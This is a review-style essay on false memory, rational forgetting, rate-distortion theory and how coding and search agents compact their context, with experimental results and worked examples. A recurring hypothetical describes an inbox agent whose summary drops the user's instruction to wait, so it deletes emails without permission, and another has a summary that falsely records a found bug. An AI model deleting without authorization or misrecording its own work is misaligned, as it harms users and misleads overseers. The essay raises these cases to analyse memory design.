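Carpenter and Schacter (2017) studied a case in which the benefit comes before the false memory. Participants saw overlapping scenes, such as a man with a toy in one room and a boy with the same toy in another. They then had to work out which people were connected through a shared object, although they had never seen those people together. They also answered questions about background details, such as the colour of a sofa.

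People who had correctly connected two scenes were more likely to attribute a detail of one scene to the other than people who had failed to connect them, but only when the questions about details came after the inference test. When those questions came first, people who later connected the scenes made about as many of these errors as people who did not.

The extra errors appeared only when people were tested on the details after drawing the inference, which suggests that bringing the two scenes together to draw it mixed up their details. People might instead have merged the scenes when they first looked at them, making the inference easier and the details harder to keep apart, but in that case the extra errors should have appeared whichever test came first.

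The result supports Schacter's by-product argument because it ties the errors to a particular useful act. It doesn't support Howe's bolder claim, since the participants had already drawn the inference correctly and gained nothing from misremembering the sofa. It also suggests that someone who wrote down the details of both scenes before connecting them could draw the inference and still have an accurate record.

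### Creative people and false memories

If the same associations produce both false memories and solutions, people who are good at one kind of creative thinking might make more memory errors. Dewhurst and colleagues (2011), whom Schacter cites in his defence, found this link for convergent thinking (finding the single answer that fits) but not for divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas).

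The study measured convergent thinking with the same kind of three-word puzzle that Howe's group used, so the correlation is roughly what spreading activation predicts and is a narrow basis for claims about creativity in general. Thakral and colleagues (2021), who include Schacter, take a broader view and treat creativity and false memory as both resulting from a flexible memory system. Correlations between people don't show whether any particular false memory helped the person who had it. Someone with rich associations might solve more puzzles and make more memory errors without the errors helping to solve the puzzles.

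### Benefits to knowledge and benefits to life

In *What are the benefits of memory distortion?* (2015), the philosopher Jordi Fernández distinguishes two senses in which a memory can be beneficial. A memory has an epistemic benefit if it gives someone good evidence for a belief about the past. It has an adaptive benefit if representing the past as the memory presents it helps them achieve a goal, such as feeling a certain emotion or making sense of their own behaviour. The same memory can help with one goal but not another.

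A memory can help someone who has no good reason to trust it. In one of Fernández's examples, a man with a poor memory for timetables seems to remember that his bus comes at 10. It does, and he gets to his meeting. If his memory for timetables had been excellent and the bus had come half an hour late, his belief would have been well founded, but he would have missed the start of the meeting.

A false memory of "sleep" doesn't tell the solver whether the word was on the list. It is associated with better puzzle solving, but on Fernández's definition this is an adaptive benefit only if it comes from representing the past in that way. If activation explains the results, the solver gains nothing from believing that the experimenter read out "sleep".

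In their first paper, Howe and colleagues offer an example that fits the definition better. An animal finds tracks and droppings at a watering hole and later misremembers having seen the predator itself. The false detail will make it more careful when it returns than an animal that correctly remembers seeing no predator. The example is hypothetical, though, and an animal that remembered the tracks and understood what they meant would be just as careful. Howe and colleagues also mention people who remember their past as happier than it was, which researchers have linked to better control of emotions. An accurate memory couldn't so easily replace this one, because the inaccuracy is what makes the person feel better.

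An agent working from a summary can be in a position like the puzzle solver's. Suppose the summary records that the agent found a bug in the code that reads dates, when it had only opened the file. If the code does contain a bug, the false record may help the agent fix it sooner. But a line recommending that it check the date code would probably help as much. Giving the two versions to different copies of the agent and comparing their work would test this. Howe's participants could test an idea within seconds, by trying "tree" with "apple", "family" and "house", whereas an agent whose summary records that it has already run the tests has little reason to run them again.

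## When is it rational to forget?

Forgetting might help someone even when it creates no false memories, because keeping some memories available takes more resources than they are worth. In psychologists' precise version of this idea, the right time to forget something depends on how likely the person is to need it again. According to a more ambitious theory, forgetting would improve people's decisions even if remembering took no resources.

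### The probability of needing a memory

The psychologist John Anderson, working with Robert Milson in 1989 and Lael Schooler in 1991, asked what a well-designed memory would do, given the demands of people's surroundings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Rational Analysis* explains that this approach, called rational analysis, predicts behaviour from a statistical model of the environment, and that early versions assumed very little about how the mind computes.

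Someone trying to recall a name has too many memories to consider them all. Let *p* be the probability that she needs a particular memory now, *G* what she gains by retrieving it, and *C* the cost of considering it. According to *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991), the search should take memories in descending order of *p* and stop once *C* > *pG*, when the expected gain from considering another memory is less than *C*. The remaining memories are still stored, and a good cue could make them available again by raising *p*.

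The rule also applies to an agent if *C* is the cost of keeping an item in the context for one more turn. An old error log adds this cost every turn, even if the agent never uses it again. Suppose that *p* is 0.5 divided by the square root of *t*, the number of turns since the agent last used the item, with *G* = 10 and *C* = 1. The expected value of keeping the item is 5 one turn after use, 2.5 after 4 turns, 1.25 after 16 and 1 after 25. At 25 turns it equals *C*, so the agent should drop an item it hasn't used for longer than that. Doubling *G* would extend the limit to 100 turns.

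This calculation looks only one turn ahead, which makes sense if the agent can get the item back. If dropping it is final, the agent should wait longer than 25 turns, because a single use would make the item likely to be useful again. (Items that are rarely needed but very costly to lose are a harder case.)

### Headlines, speech to children and email

The example uses a square root because the chance of needing something does seem to fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Anderson and Milson had based their model on library loans and computer files, which are only analogies for memory, so Anderson and Schooler looked for records of demands on human memory. They used two years of *New York Times* headlines, transcripts of speech to children and nearly five years of Anderson's own email. Readers who see "Qaddafi" in a headline have to retrieve what they know about him, and someone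 who receives an email has to remember something about the sender.

They then tested how well the previous 100 days, or the previous 100 utterances to a child, predicted what came next. A word that had appeared in headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20 per cent chance of appearing the next day. For email senders, the chance was slightly lower than the past rate, and for words spoken to children it was about three quarters of that rate.

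The time since a word last appeared mattered too. By their fitted curve, a word from yesterday's headlines had about a one in eight chance of appearing today, compared with about one in 40 for a word last seen ten days ago and one in 200 for a word last seen 100 days ago. The curve is a power function: the odds are proportional to the time since last use raised to a negative power (−0.73 for headlines, −0.77 for speech and −0.83 for email). If the odds had instead decayed exponentially, falling by the same fraction every day, an equally steep drop over the first ten days would have left a chance of less than one in a hundred million after 100 days.

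Human forgetting has a similar shape. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much effort he saved when relearning lists of nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days, and a power function fits his results well. Its exponent is much smaller, at −0.126, but Anderson and Schooler predicted only that the shapes would match, which makes their theory easier to satisfy.

A less obvious match between memory and the environment provides a better test. A word that had appeared twice close together was more likely to return within a few days than a word whose two appearances were far apart, but less likely to return after a long gap. People in memory experiments show the same pattern when recalling material they studied twice. Two mentions in quick succession often belong to a passing story. Similarly, an agent may read one error log five times in ten minutes and never need it again.

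Anderson and Schooler believe memory has this form because the environment does, but they grant that the match could be accidental. Headlines are too recent to have influenced human evolution, so their explanation requires either that much older demands followed the same pattern or that memory adjusts to its surroundings during a person's life. An agent's needs may not decline in the same way, so a developer would have to measure how often agents use tool results of different ages.

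### Overfitting, and forgetting as a remedy

Rational analysis would give no reason to forget if considering memories took no time or effort. *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (Richards and Frankland, 2017) offers a different reason, based on the statistical problem of overfitting.

Suppose a woman times four walks. She takes 12 minutes for 1 kilometre, 18 for 2, 33 for 3 and 37 for 4. Her usual pace is 10 minutes per kilometre, and the differences come from traffic lights and other chance events. A cubic curve, which has terms in *x*, *x*² and *x*³, passes through all four points but predicts that she will walk 5 kilometres in 10 minutes. The best straight line misses her times by up to 3.5 minutes but predicts 47.5 minutes for 5 kilometres, close to the 50 expected at her usual pace. The cubic curve has overfitted, meaning it fits the chance variation as well as the pattern.

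Regularization is a family of techniques for reducing overfitting. One of them picks the curve with the lowest value of

misfit + λ × complexity

where misfit is the sum of the squared errors, complexity is the sum of the squared coefficients of *x*² and *x*³, and λ sets how much complexity counts. With λ at zero, this gives the cubic curve. As λ increases, the curve straightens towards the line. If the penalty also covered the slope, a large enough λ would flatten the line and predict 25 minutes for every walk, so it is possible to simplify too much.

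Richards and Frankland argue that forgetting protects people in a similar way, and the University of Toronto's *Why forgetting is really important for memory* makes the comparison explicit. In their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Forgetting Can Make You Smarter*, they say that the goal of memory is to optimize decisions, not to carry information through time. They claim that forgetting prevents overfitting to particular past events and makes people more flexible by reducing the influence of outdated information.

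Discover's *Why Do We Forget Things* illustrates overfitting with a dog bite. Someone bitten in a park who remembered every detail of the dog and the park might not know to be wary of a different dog in a different park. According to Discover, Richards and Frankland deny that simplified memories are side effects of limits on memory. This view goes further than Schacter's, which treats errors as by-products of something useful, because it holds that losing detail is itself useful.

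But the walker can draw a straight line without throwing away her notes. The line uses all four records, and losing one would probably make her estimate worse. Regularization limits how closely a prediction follows the data, but it doesn't delete the data. Forgetting is therefore a good remedy only if a person can't otherwise stop the details from influencing her decisions. That may be true of brains, if the same connections both store events and produce predictions. The theory could be tested on people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who should be worse than others at generalizing if it is right.

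Anything in an agent's context can affect what the model does next, so it may be worth removing some of it. A transcript on disk has no effect until the agent opens it, so developers can get the benefit of forgetting without destroying the record.

In *How Forgetting Aids Heuristic Inference* (2005), Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig used computer simulations to show how forgetting can help with judgments such as which of two cities is larger. A person who recognizes only one of the cities can follow a simple rule and choose that one. The rule often works because people hear more about large cities, but someone who recognizes both cities can't use it. Ten cities make 45 possible pairs. A person who recognizes all ten can't use the rule on any pair, whereas one who recognizes five can use it on 25. In the simulations, forgetting improved accuracy by making it more likely that only one city was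 familiar.

But this benefit depends on how the person decides. Someone who remembered every mention of every city could count the mentions and do at least as well. As with overfitting, losing information helps because the person is limited in how they can use it.

### What an agent gains by carrying less

A shorter context could help an agent in several ways that are easy to confuse. It lowers the cost of each call. It may also leave less old material to distract the model from the current task. If the shorter text states a general pattern, the agent may generalize better to new cases.

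Restoring an agent's full history at no charge would harm its work if compaction had helped by removing distractions, but not if it had only saved money. Better generalization would show up only on new cases, so experiments in which an agent compacts its history and then finishes the same task can't show that compaction improves generalization. Experiments in which agents store lessons and reuse them on later tasks come closer.

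The evidence is clearest on cost. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) compared three ways of handling history in SWE-agent, a coding agent whose context consists mostly of tool output. The first kept everything. The second, called observation masking, kept the agent's reasoning and actions but replaced any tool output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder. The third had a model summarize older turns and kept the last ten intact. The study tested all three on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with five model setups.

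| Model | Solved (%): full history | Masked | Summarized | Cost per problem ($): full history | Masked | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 1.12 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

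Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five setups, but none of the increases in problems solved was statistically significant. In the last setup, both methods significantly reduced the number solved, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that efficient methods save money without a significant loss. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the summarizing agent unexpectedly took more turns per problem than the masking agent, averaging 52 compared with 44. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop.

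The best cut-off also varied between agents. A ten-turn window worked well in SWE-agent but badly in OpenHands, another coding agent, where masking matched summarizing only after the researchers lengthened the window to 58 turns. They think OpenHands needs a longer window because it keeps failed attempts in its history, and these use up turns. In terms of rational analysis, the two agents have different need curves, so the same cut-off can be far too early for one of them.

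### Is a long context distracting?

Researchers use the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's performance as its context grows. Drew Breunig, who writes about context design for agents, lists four ways a long context can do harm in *The State of Context Engineering* (2026). An error can enter the context and keep influencing the model (poisoning). The model can rely too heavily on the context and neglect what it learned in training (distraction, in a narrower sense). Irrelevant material can affect its answers (confusion), and parts of the context can contradict each other (clash).

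Breunig's example of poisoning is Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon*. In the original game, the player gets past a guard by giving him lemonade, but in a later remake the guard wants tea. The model mistakenly treated the tea as necessary and spent many hours looking for it. Clearing its context might have ended the search, but a summary that included "find the tea" would have prolonged it. Whether compaction corrects this kind of error therefore depends on what the summary includes.

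*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can choose when to compact. At regular intervals, the harness prompts the model to go through a short checklist. The model should compact if it has just settled part of the problem or is nearing an answer, and continue without compacting if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must support its decision with quotations from its own record.

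On three sets of competition mathematics problems, models that timed their own compaction scored up to 18.1 percentage points higher than models that never compacted. But the self-timed models used between 29,000 and 93,000 tokens per question, compared with about 16,000 for models that never compacted, so at least part of the gain probably came from extra reasoning. The comparison with compaction at fixed intervals is fairer because Li and colleagues gave both methods similar amounts of text. Self-timed compaction did better in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test.

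They also ran three open-weight models on web-search questions. GLM-4.7-Flash answered 36.6 per cent correctly without compaction, 41.5 per cent when it summarized after filling 30 per cent of its window, and 46.4 per cent when it chose when to summarize. Even deleting the entire history at the 30 per cent mark raised the score to 38.2 per cent, and the other two models improved too. Agents that kept everything had to stop when their window was full, so the others may have done better because they could go on searching rather than because they had less to distract them.

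The checklist was essential. When GLM-4.7-Flash decided for itself without the checklist, its score fell to 41.0 per cent, no better than at fixed intervals. The strongest current models might manage without it, but Li and colleagues didn't test any.

Badly timed compaction can also undo progress. In one experiment with twelve compactions at fixed intervals, the model's answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. If the model had skipped compaction whenever its current answer was right, it would have scored 52.9 per cent instead of 41.4. A real agent couldn't follow that policy because it would need to know the right answers, but the gap shows how much timing could matter.

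None of these comparisons isolates the effect of distraction. Anthropic has reported a 29 per cent improvement on an internal search test from clearing old tool results, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the gain came from clearer context or extra room. Salle and colleagues found that benchmark scores barely change with the compaction threshold. A cleaner experiment would give two copies of an agent the same number of remaining steps and ample room, and remove the old material from only one.

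### How much compaction disrupts a task

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured the harm more directly. The researchers chose 200 search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of twelve recent models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the original run had left.

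On average, the agent now finished 56.7 per cent of the tasks. It finished 68.5 per cent with the best compactor, Claude Opus 5, and 46.0 per cent with the worst. In more than 90 per cent of the failures, the agent ran out of steps, often after repeating earlier work. An agent with its full history might also sometimes need more steps than one successful run took, so the summaries may not have caused every failure. The coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, so cutting them to a tenth of their length was much more compression than an agent with a modern context window would need.

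To find out what had gone wrong, Chen and colleagues used a model to list the information the agent needed at each interruption and compare it with the summary. The model classified 69 per cent of these items as preserved, 25 per cent as omitted and nearly 6 per cent as distorted. In failed runs, agents were more likely to repeat finished work when the summary lacked an important fact. Runs that ended early were more likely to have a summary that presented an open question as settled. The researchers checked only some of the model's judgments by hand.

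When compaction happened late rather than early, the success rate fell from 52.9 to 34.6 per cent on search tasks but rose from 64.0 to 86.1 per cent on coding tasks. A coding agent's edits remain in its files, whereas what a search agent has found and ruled out exists only in its context.

Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue with no history or summary. After an early interruption, it solved 66.7 per cent of the coding tasks, slightly more than with a summary, but only 26.9 per cent of the search tasks. The gain *G* from keeping an item should therefore count only the work the agent saves by not having to find it again. This saving is very small for a file the agent can reopen in one step, even if it is certain to need the file, but can be large for a lead that took twenty searches to rule out.

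## What should a limited memory be accurate about?

An agent gains more by keeping an item when it is more likely to need the item again and when the item would take more work to recover. In a memory of fixed size, keeping one item can mean dropping another. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the best accuracy that any memory of a given size can achieve. To use it, someone must first decide how bad each kind of error is, because the theory doesn't determine that.

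### Rate, distortion and the choice of measure

The rate of a memory is the average number of bits it uses for each experience. One bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question. The distortion is the average cost of the errors in what a person or program later reconstructs from the memory. This cost comes from a distortion measure, *d*(*x*, *x̂*), which assigns a number to each way of reconstructing an original *x* as *x̂*. The rate-distortion function is then

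R(D) = the fewest bits for which the expected value of *d*(*x*, *x̂*) is at most D

When D is zero, the memory has to be exact in every respect the measure counts. As D increases, the memory needs fewer bits, until it holds nothing about the particular experience and its user has to guess from general knowledge.

Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, give the example of MP3 files, which take up roughly a tenth of the space of uncompressed sound, partly because they are imprecise about frequencies that people have trouble telling apart. A listener loses almost nothing from this imprecision, but a scientist who wanted to measure those frequencies would lose a great deal.

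Engineers most often measure the error in a reconstruction by its squared difference from the original. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2018), in *Semantic Compression of Episodic Memories*, point out that this works well for small errors but badly for strong compression, where it leads to blurry images whose content people struggle to identify.

The theory also doesn't support the claim that loss can be useful in itself. A larger memory can always store what a smaller one would have stored and leave the remaining space empty, so extra bits never increase the lowest achievable distortion. Loss is therefore a drawback of limited size. The claim that restoring the lost material would do harm needs a further assumption, such as that the extra details would distract whoever reads them.

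### Four histories and one bit

Suppose an agent's history concerns one of two topics, A or B, and contains one of two permissions, "may delete" or "must ask". The four combinations are equally likely. Recording both the topic and the permission takes two bits, but the memory holds only one.

A designer might weight errors by how much of the text each subject takes up. If the topic fills most of the conversation, a wrong topic might get a weight of 0.9 and a wrong permission 0.1. An agent that stores only one of them, and guesses the other wrong half the time, has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if it stores the topic and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if it stores the permission.

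Now suppose the designer weights errors by their consequences: 1 for a wrong topic, 2 for asking when the user had already agreed, and 20 for deleting without permission. If the agent stores the permission, it gets the topic wrong half the time, so its average weighted error is 0.5. If it stores the topic instead, the average is 1 if it asks whenever it is unsure and 10 if it deletes without asking.

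| What the memory stores | Loss weighted by share of text | Loss weighted by consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.05 | 1 if the agent asks, 10 if it deletes |
| Permission | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Under each measure, the better of these two memories does as well as any one-bit memory can. They are the same size and each loses one of the two facts, so neither the compression ratio nor the number of facts preserved would show which is better.

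The example also shows that the value of remembering a permission depends on what the agent does without it. If the loss from a needless question were only 0.5, an agent could store the topic, always ask, and lose 0.25 on average, which is better than storing the permission. A cautious default can therefore make up for some forgetting, but only if the agent notices that it doesn't know what is permitted. In the inbox case, the summary lists 300 candidates for deletion and includes no condition, so the agent has no obvious reason to be unsure and may behave like the one that loses 10.

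A real summary has room for far more than one bit, so if the compactor drops the short instruction to wait, lack of space is probably not the reason. More likely, it ranked the instruction below other material, in effect using a measure closer to the first than to the second.

### Where human memory might get its measure

Nagy, Török and Orbán propose that semantic memory supplies the distortion measure for episodic memory. They treat semantic memory as a generative model, a statistical model that can produce typical experiences from a small number of hidden variables. In a sketch, one such variable might be the kind of object shown. To remember the sketch, a person infers these variables and stores them. At recall, the model fills in the remaining details with likely ones. On this account, an error counts as small if it leaves the hidden variables unchanged and large if it turns a pair of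 glasses into a dumbbell.

They add that researchers can learn about the measure from people's errors. In one experiment they cite, people had to tell short sound recordings apart. Longer recordings contain more information, but they helped only when the recordings had different textures, such as rain and applause. People did worse with longer recordings of the same texture. If people store only the statistics of a texture, two long recordings of rain will leave almost the same memory.

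Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, tested the proposal with neural networks that squeeze an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. The training minimizes

distortion + β × rate

so a larger β produces stronger compression. They trained one network on chess positions from real games, using between 0.1 and 90 per cent of a set of about 250,000 to imitate different levels of skill. With more training, the network reconstructed positions from games much more accurately, but it improved less on boards with the pieces shuffled at random. Human players show a similar pattern. After looking at a game position for less than ten seconds, amateurs can replace around five pieces and grandmasters nearly all of them, but the experts' advantage shrinks on shuffled boards.

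Another network, trained on excerpts from Wikipedia, made the DRM error. When it reconstructed lists of related words, it included the missing word about as often as the words that had been on the list. It also recalled these lists better than lists of unrelated words. Both the error and the better recall arise because the network saves space by storing a mixture of topics and regenerating words that fit them. This makes Schacter's by-product argument more precise, because the compression itself produces the error.

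It also suggests that filling gaps with likely details can make recall more accurate on average, a benefit that Schacter's examples of imagination and generalization leave out. Someone who half remembers a kitchen and assumes it had a kettle will usually be right.

The theory treats forgetting as a gradual move to lower rates, which is reasonable if the probability of needing a memory falls over time. Details should disappear before the gist. In a DRM study by Toglia and colleagues, recall of the studied words fell sharply over three weeks, while false recall of the missing words hardly changed. The sketch network behaved similarly. As compression increased, its reconstructions of an ambiguous drawing looked more like typical glasses or typical dumbbells, depending on the label. People's drawings from memory shift in the same way after longer delays.

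These are resemblances between patterns of error, and a different measure could produce similar patterns, because errors also depend on what someone already knows and how much they can store. The Wikipedia network had learned some odd associations, such as a strong link between "chair" and "organization". The theory also has trouble explaining the gist errors that Guerin and colleagues studied, because compression can't have removed details that people still had in memory.

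In *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,152 pairs of pictures from experiments in which people had to distinguish a picture they had seen from a similar one. People found this easier for pairs that lost more information when neural networks compressed one picture into the other. This does not show that loss helps memory directly, because nobody varied how much the participants themselves forgot. Two pictures that differ more to begin with will probably be easier to tell apart and also score higher on this kind of loss. The researchers also found that people did worse on pictures whose compression discarded more information for each unit of distortion.

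### Knowing what is typical isn't enough

A model of typical experiences improves compression by allowing short codes for common cases. Bates and Jacobs compare this to Morse code, in which the most frequent letters have the shortest signals. In *Adaptive allocation of human visual working memory capacity during statistical and categorical learning*, Bates, Lerch and colleagues (2019) found evidence that people exploit such regularities. Participants memorized plant-like objects with leaves of different widths. They gave more correct answers when most widths were close to an average than when the widths were spread evenly over the range.

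Even when we know which widths are common, how much an error in width matters depends on what the person is doing. Nagy, Orbán and Wu (2025) write in *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory* that in experiments on learning categories, people's memory becomes more accurate for the features that define the category and less accurate for the others. They also note that a distortion measure can give extra weight to errors about danger or reward. Bates and Jacobs built a neural network that could compress images for tasks such as classification as well as for reconstruction.

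Newsletters make up most of the inbox agent's history, so a measure based on typical content might favour keeping them. Including danger in the measure would favour keeping the instruction to wait, even if the user mentioned it only once.

Nagy, Orbán and Wu also identify a weakness in rate-distortion theory as an account of memory. The theory assumes a person already has a correct, unchanging model of the world. Under that assumption, a surprising event is probably a coincidence that won't recur, so an efficient memory should drop it first. But people tend to remember surprising events in unusual detail.

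Their example is someone learning to make coffee with a stovetop pot. She keeps track of the beans and the quantity but ignores the water temperature. After many good cups, one tastes terrible because the water was too cold and the grounds burned while it heated. She can't work this out from memory because she kept no record of the earlier temperatures. Her memory was efficient given what she believed about coffee, but it left out the evidence that would have corrected that belief.

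Nagy, Orbán and Wu suggest that the brain compresses expected events heavily and keeps surprising events in more detail. In simulations, learners that had to discover how many categories there were did much better if they kept a few past examples as well as their current theory, and better still if those examples were surprising. They acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether the examples would still help if the learner stored them in compressed form.

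A compactor could make the coffee drinker's mistake. If an agent believes that a bug is in the code that reads dates, its summary may leave out a test result that doesn't fit. The agent will then have less reason to change its mind, and the more confidently the summary states the belief, the longer the agent may keep looking in the wrong place.

### Compressing before the question is known

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply rate-distortion theory to language models and agents. They define distortion as the expected loss on the later task and look for the compactor that minimizes it within a fixed number of bits. No real compactor can calculate this loss, because it depends on the right answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. Each method uses a substitute, such as how recent a piece of text is, how much attention the model has given it, or a model's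 judgment of its importance.

They also derive a lower limit on the probability of error:

P(error) ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂|Y|

Here *Q* is the question, *Y* the right answer and |*Y*| the number of possible answers. H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows the question but not the history. The limit applies when B is smaller than the number of bits the answer requires from the history.

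For example, suppose that one of 1,024 equally likely emails contains a contract, and the user will ask which one. The uncertainty is 10 bits, and log₂ 1,024 is also 10. An agent with 4 bits of memory must be wrong at least (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 50 per cent of the time. The actual error rate is much higher, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 cases, so the agent can be right at most 16 times in 1,024, or under 2 per cent of the time.

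The formula gives no useful bound for a permission. "May delete" or "must ask" is one bit of uncertainty with two possible answers, so the formula shows only that an agent with no memory would have an error rate of at least (1 − 0 − 1) / 1 = 0, when it would actually be wrong half the time. The derivation also counts all wrong answers equally, so it can't distinguish a needless question from an unauthorized deletion.

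Even a 2,000-token summary can hold thousands of bits, more than enough to answer almost any single question, but it has to cover many possible questions at once. Colaco and Lahjouji put the capacity lost by not knowing the question at H(Q), the uncertainty about which question will come. A compactor with B bits would effectively have about B − H(Q).

This estimate can be far too low. Suppose a history contains 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, and the user will ask about one of them at random. A compactor that is given the question in advance needs to store only one bit. The uncertainty about the question is about 10 bits, so the estimate implies that 11 bits are enough for a compactor that isn't given the question. But with 11 bits it can store only 11 of the facts, and it would have to guess the other 989. To guarantee a correct answer, it needs all 1,000 bits.

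Tirmazi and colleagues treat this problem exactly by comparing compaction to one-way communication. One person has the history and sends a single message to a second person, who then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that, for any set of questions and any permitted error rate, the smallest sufficient summary is as long as the shortest sufficient message. Many results from decades of computer science research on such messages therefore apply directly to compaction.

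The proof covers one compaction followed by one question. It also concerns only the length of the message, so an ideal message might still be very hard for a language model to write or read.

The same approach lets us compare writing a summary with selecting pieces of the original. Tirmazi and colleagues found a set of questions for which selection needs more space than a freely written message, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

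To see how close a real compactor comes to the ideal, they gave Anthropic's compaction service a context containing 15,000 items and told it that the result would be used only to check whether a given item had been in the context. They compared its answers with those of a Bloom filter of the same size. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Adding an item sets a few of them to 1, at positions that a fixed formula calculates from the item. If any of those positions still holds a 0 when a program checks for the item later, the item was never added. If all hold a 1, it probably was, though other items may have set those bits. With ten bits per item, or about 19 kilobytes for 15,000 items, the filter wrongly accepts about 1 per cent of items that were never added.

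The compaction service's error rate was close to random guessing and substantially higher than the filter's. A control experiment showed that the errors came from information lost in compaction, not from the model's inability to check a list. The test is very different from an ordinary session, and an agent that can write files could save the list. But the service had been told exactly what the summary was for and still failed to find an efficient way to store the information, so a better choice of measure wouldn't have been enough.

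The filter is also useful because all its errors go in one direction. Suppose it holds the emails an agent must not delete. The agent will sometimes spare an email it could have deleted, but the filter will never lead it to delete a protected one. With the penalties from the earlier example, a designer would much prefer this to a memory with the same error rate that made both mistakes equally often.

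Agents also compact more than once. Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions when each summary replaces the last, whereas an agent that can retrieve what it dropped will keep a steady error rate. Loss alone needn't cause errors to accelerate. If each compaction dropped a tenth of the remaining facts at random, the total lost would be 10 per cent, then 19, then 27, so the growth would slow. For it to speed up, each summary would have to do more damage than the one before, perhaps because a missing fact makes others look unimportant. Colaco and Lahjouji say that researchers have rarely measured how errors build up over repeated compactions. They propose a benchmark for this, COMPACT-Bench, and a small experiment on ordinary hardware.

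### When can an agent treat two histories as the same?

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) measures distortion by the quality of an agent's decisions. Its main theorem gives an "exact forgetting boundary". For a given question, a set of histories can share one memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if a single action comes within ε of the best action for every history in the set. This follows because an agent that can't tell the histories apart has to act the same way in all of them. The condition doesn't depend on how similar the histories look.

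In the example with four histories, suppose the agent must either delete a batch of emails now or ask. If it accepts no loss, it can forget whether the topic was A or B but not which permission it had. If it accepts a loss of 2, it can forget everything, because the loss from asking is never more than 2.

Checking histories two at a time isn't enough. Suppose archiving or labelling would be acceptable in one history, labelling or forwarding in another, and archiving or forwarding in a third. Any two of these histories share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable in all three.

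The theorem assumes the agent already knows the question when it chooses a memory state. A compactor usually doesn't, so the condition has to hold for every question that might follow. Two histories may call for the same decision about deleting emails but different answers when the user asks which emails the agent opened. Very few histories will be interchangeable for every question, so a compactor still has to judge which questions are likely and which wrong answers would be harmful.

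Finding the best way to group the histories is NP-complete, even with a complete table of how good each action is in each history, so no known method stays fast as the number of histories grows. The paper therefore introduces DeMem, which learns a grouping from experience. DeMem has a fixed number of memory states, *K*, and separates histories only when its data show that they can't share a good action.

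The paper also proves a limit on how well any such learner can do in the worst case. With *A* possible actions and *T* decisions, the total loss is at least proportional to

T × ε* + √(A × K × T)

where ε* is the smallest worst-case loss that *K* states allow. The second part comes from learning, and its share of each decision shrinks as experience accumulates. The first part comes from compression and never shrinks. If a memory is too small to separate two histories that call for different actions, more practice won't help. The proof assumes that the decisions are independent draws from an unchanging set of situations, which fits a series of unrelated questions better than a session in which one deletion affects everything after it.

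Learning from experience is also a problem when some of the experiences are disasters. To guarantee that two histories conflict, DeMem has to try each action in each history many times. With four histories, two actions, 95 per cent confidence and a resolution of half the reward scale, the paper's formula requires about 800 trials of each combination by the ten-thousandth decision. An agent that learned in this way would have to delete emails without permission hundreds of times to establish that the permission was worth remembering. A designer who already knows this can simply tell the compactor to keep it. (Training a compactor on how well agents later perform raises a similar difficulty.)

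In tests on conversations, DeMem replaces these trials with a simpler check for conflicting answers. The main test, LoCoMo, consists of questions about long dialogues. The table shows the percentage of answers that two judging models accepted, for two answering models and some of the memory methods.

| Memory method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue in context | 68.1 | 76.3 |
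| Retrieval of relevant passages | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Mnemis, another memory system | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| DeMem | 91.1 | 92.0 |

DeMem's lead over Mnemis is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 4 points. Its lead over ordinary retrieval is much larger. With the same budget, DeMem found 83 per cent of the evidence needed for the answers, while similarity-based retrieval found 66 per cent. Similarity between pieces of dialogue also barely predicted whether the same evidence would serve for both (correlation 0.10).

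Both answering models also did much better with DeMem than with the full dialogue. DeMem's budget limits only what the model can use when it answers. The system can keep the rest in storage and choose from it after seeing the question, so the gain comes from good selection and doesn't show that losing information helps. Both models are also old, and newer ones may handle a full dialogue better. Because LoCoMo counts every wrong answer equally, a memory could score well and still omit the one instruction whose loss would do twenty times as much harm as any other mistake.

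## How do episodes turn into general knowledge?

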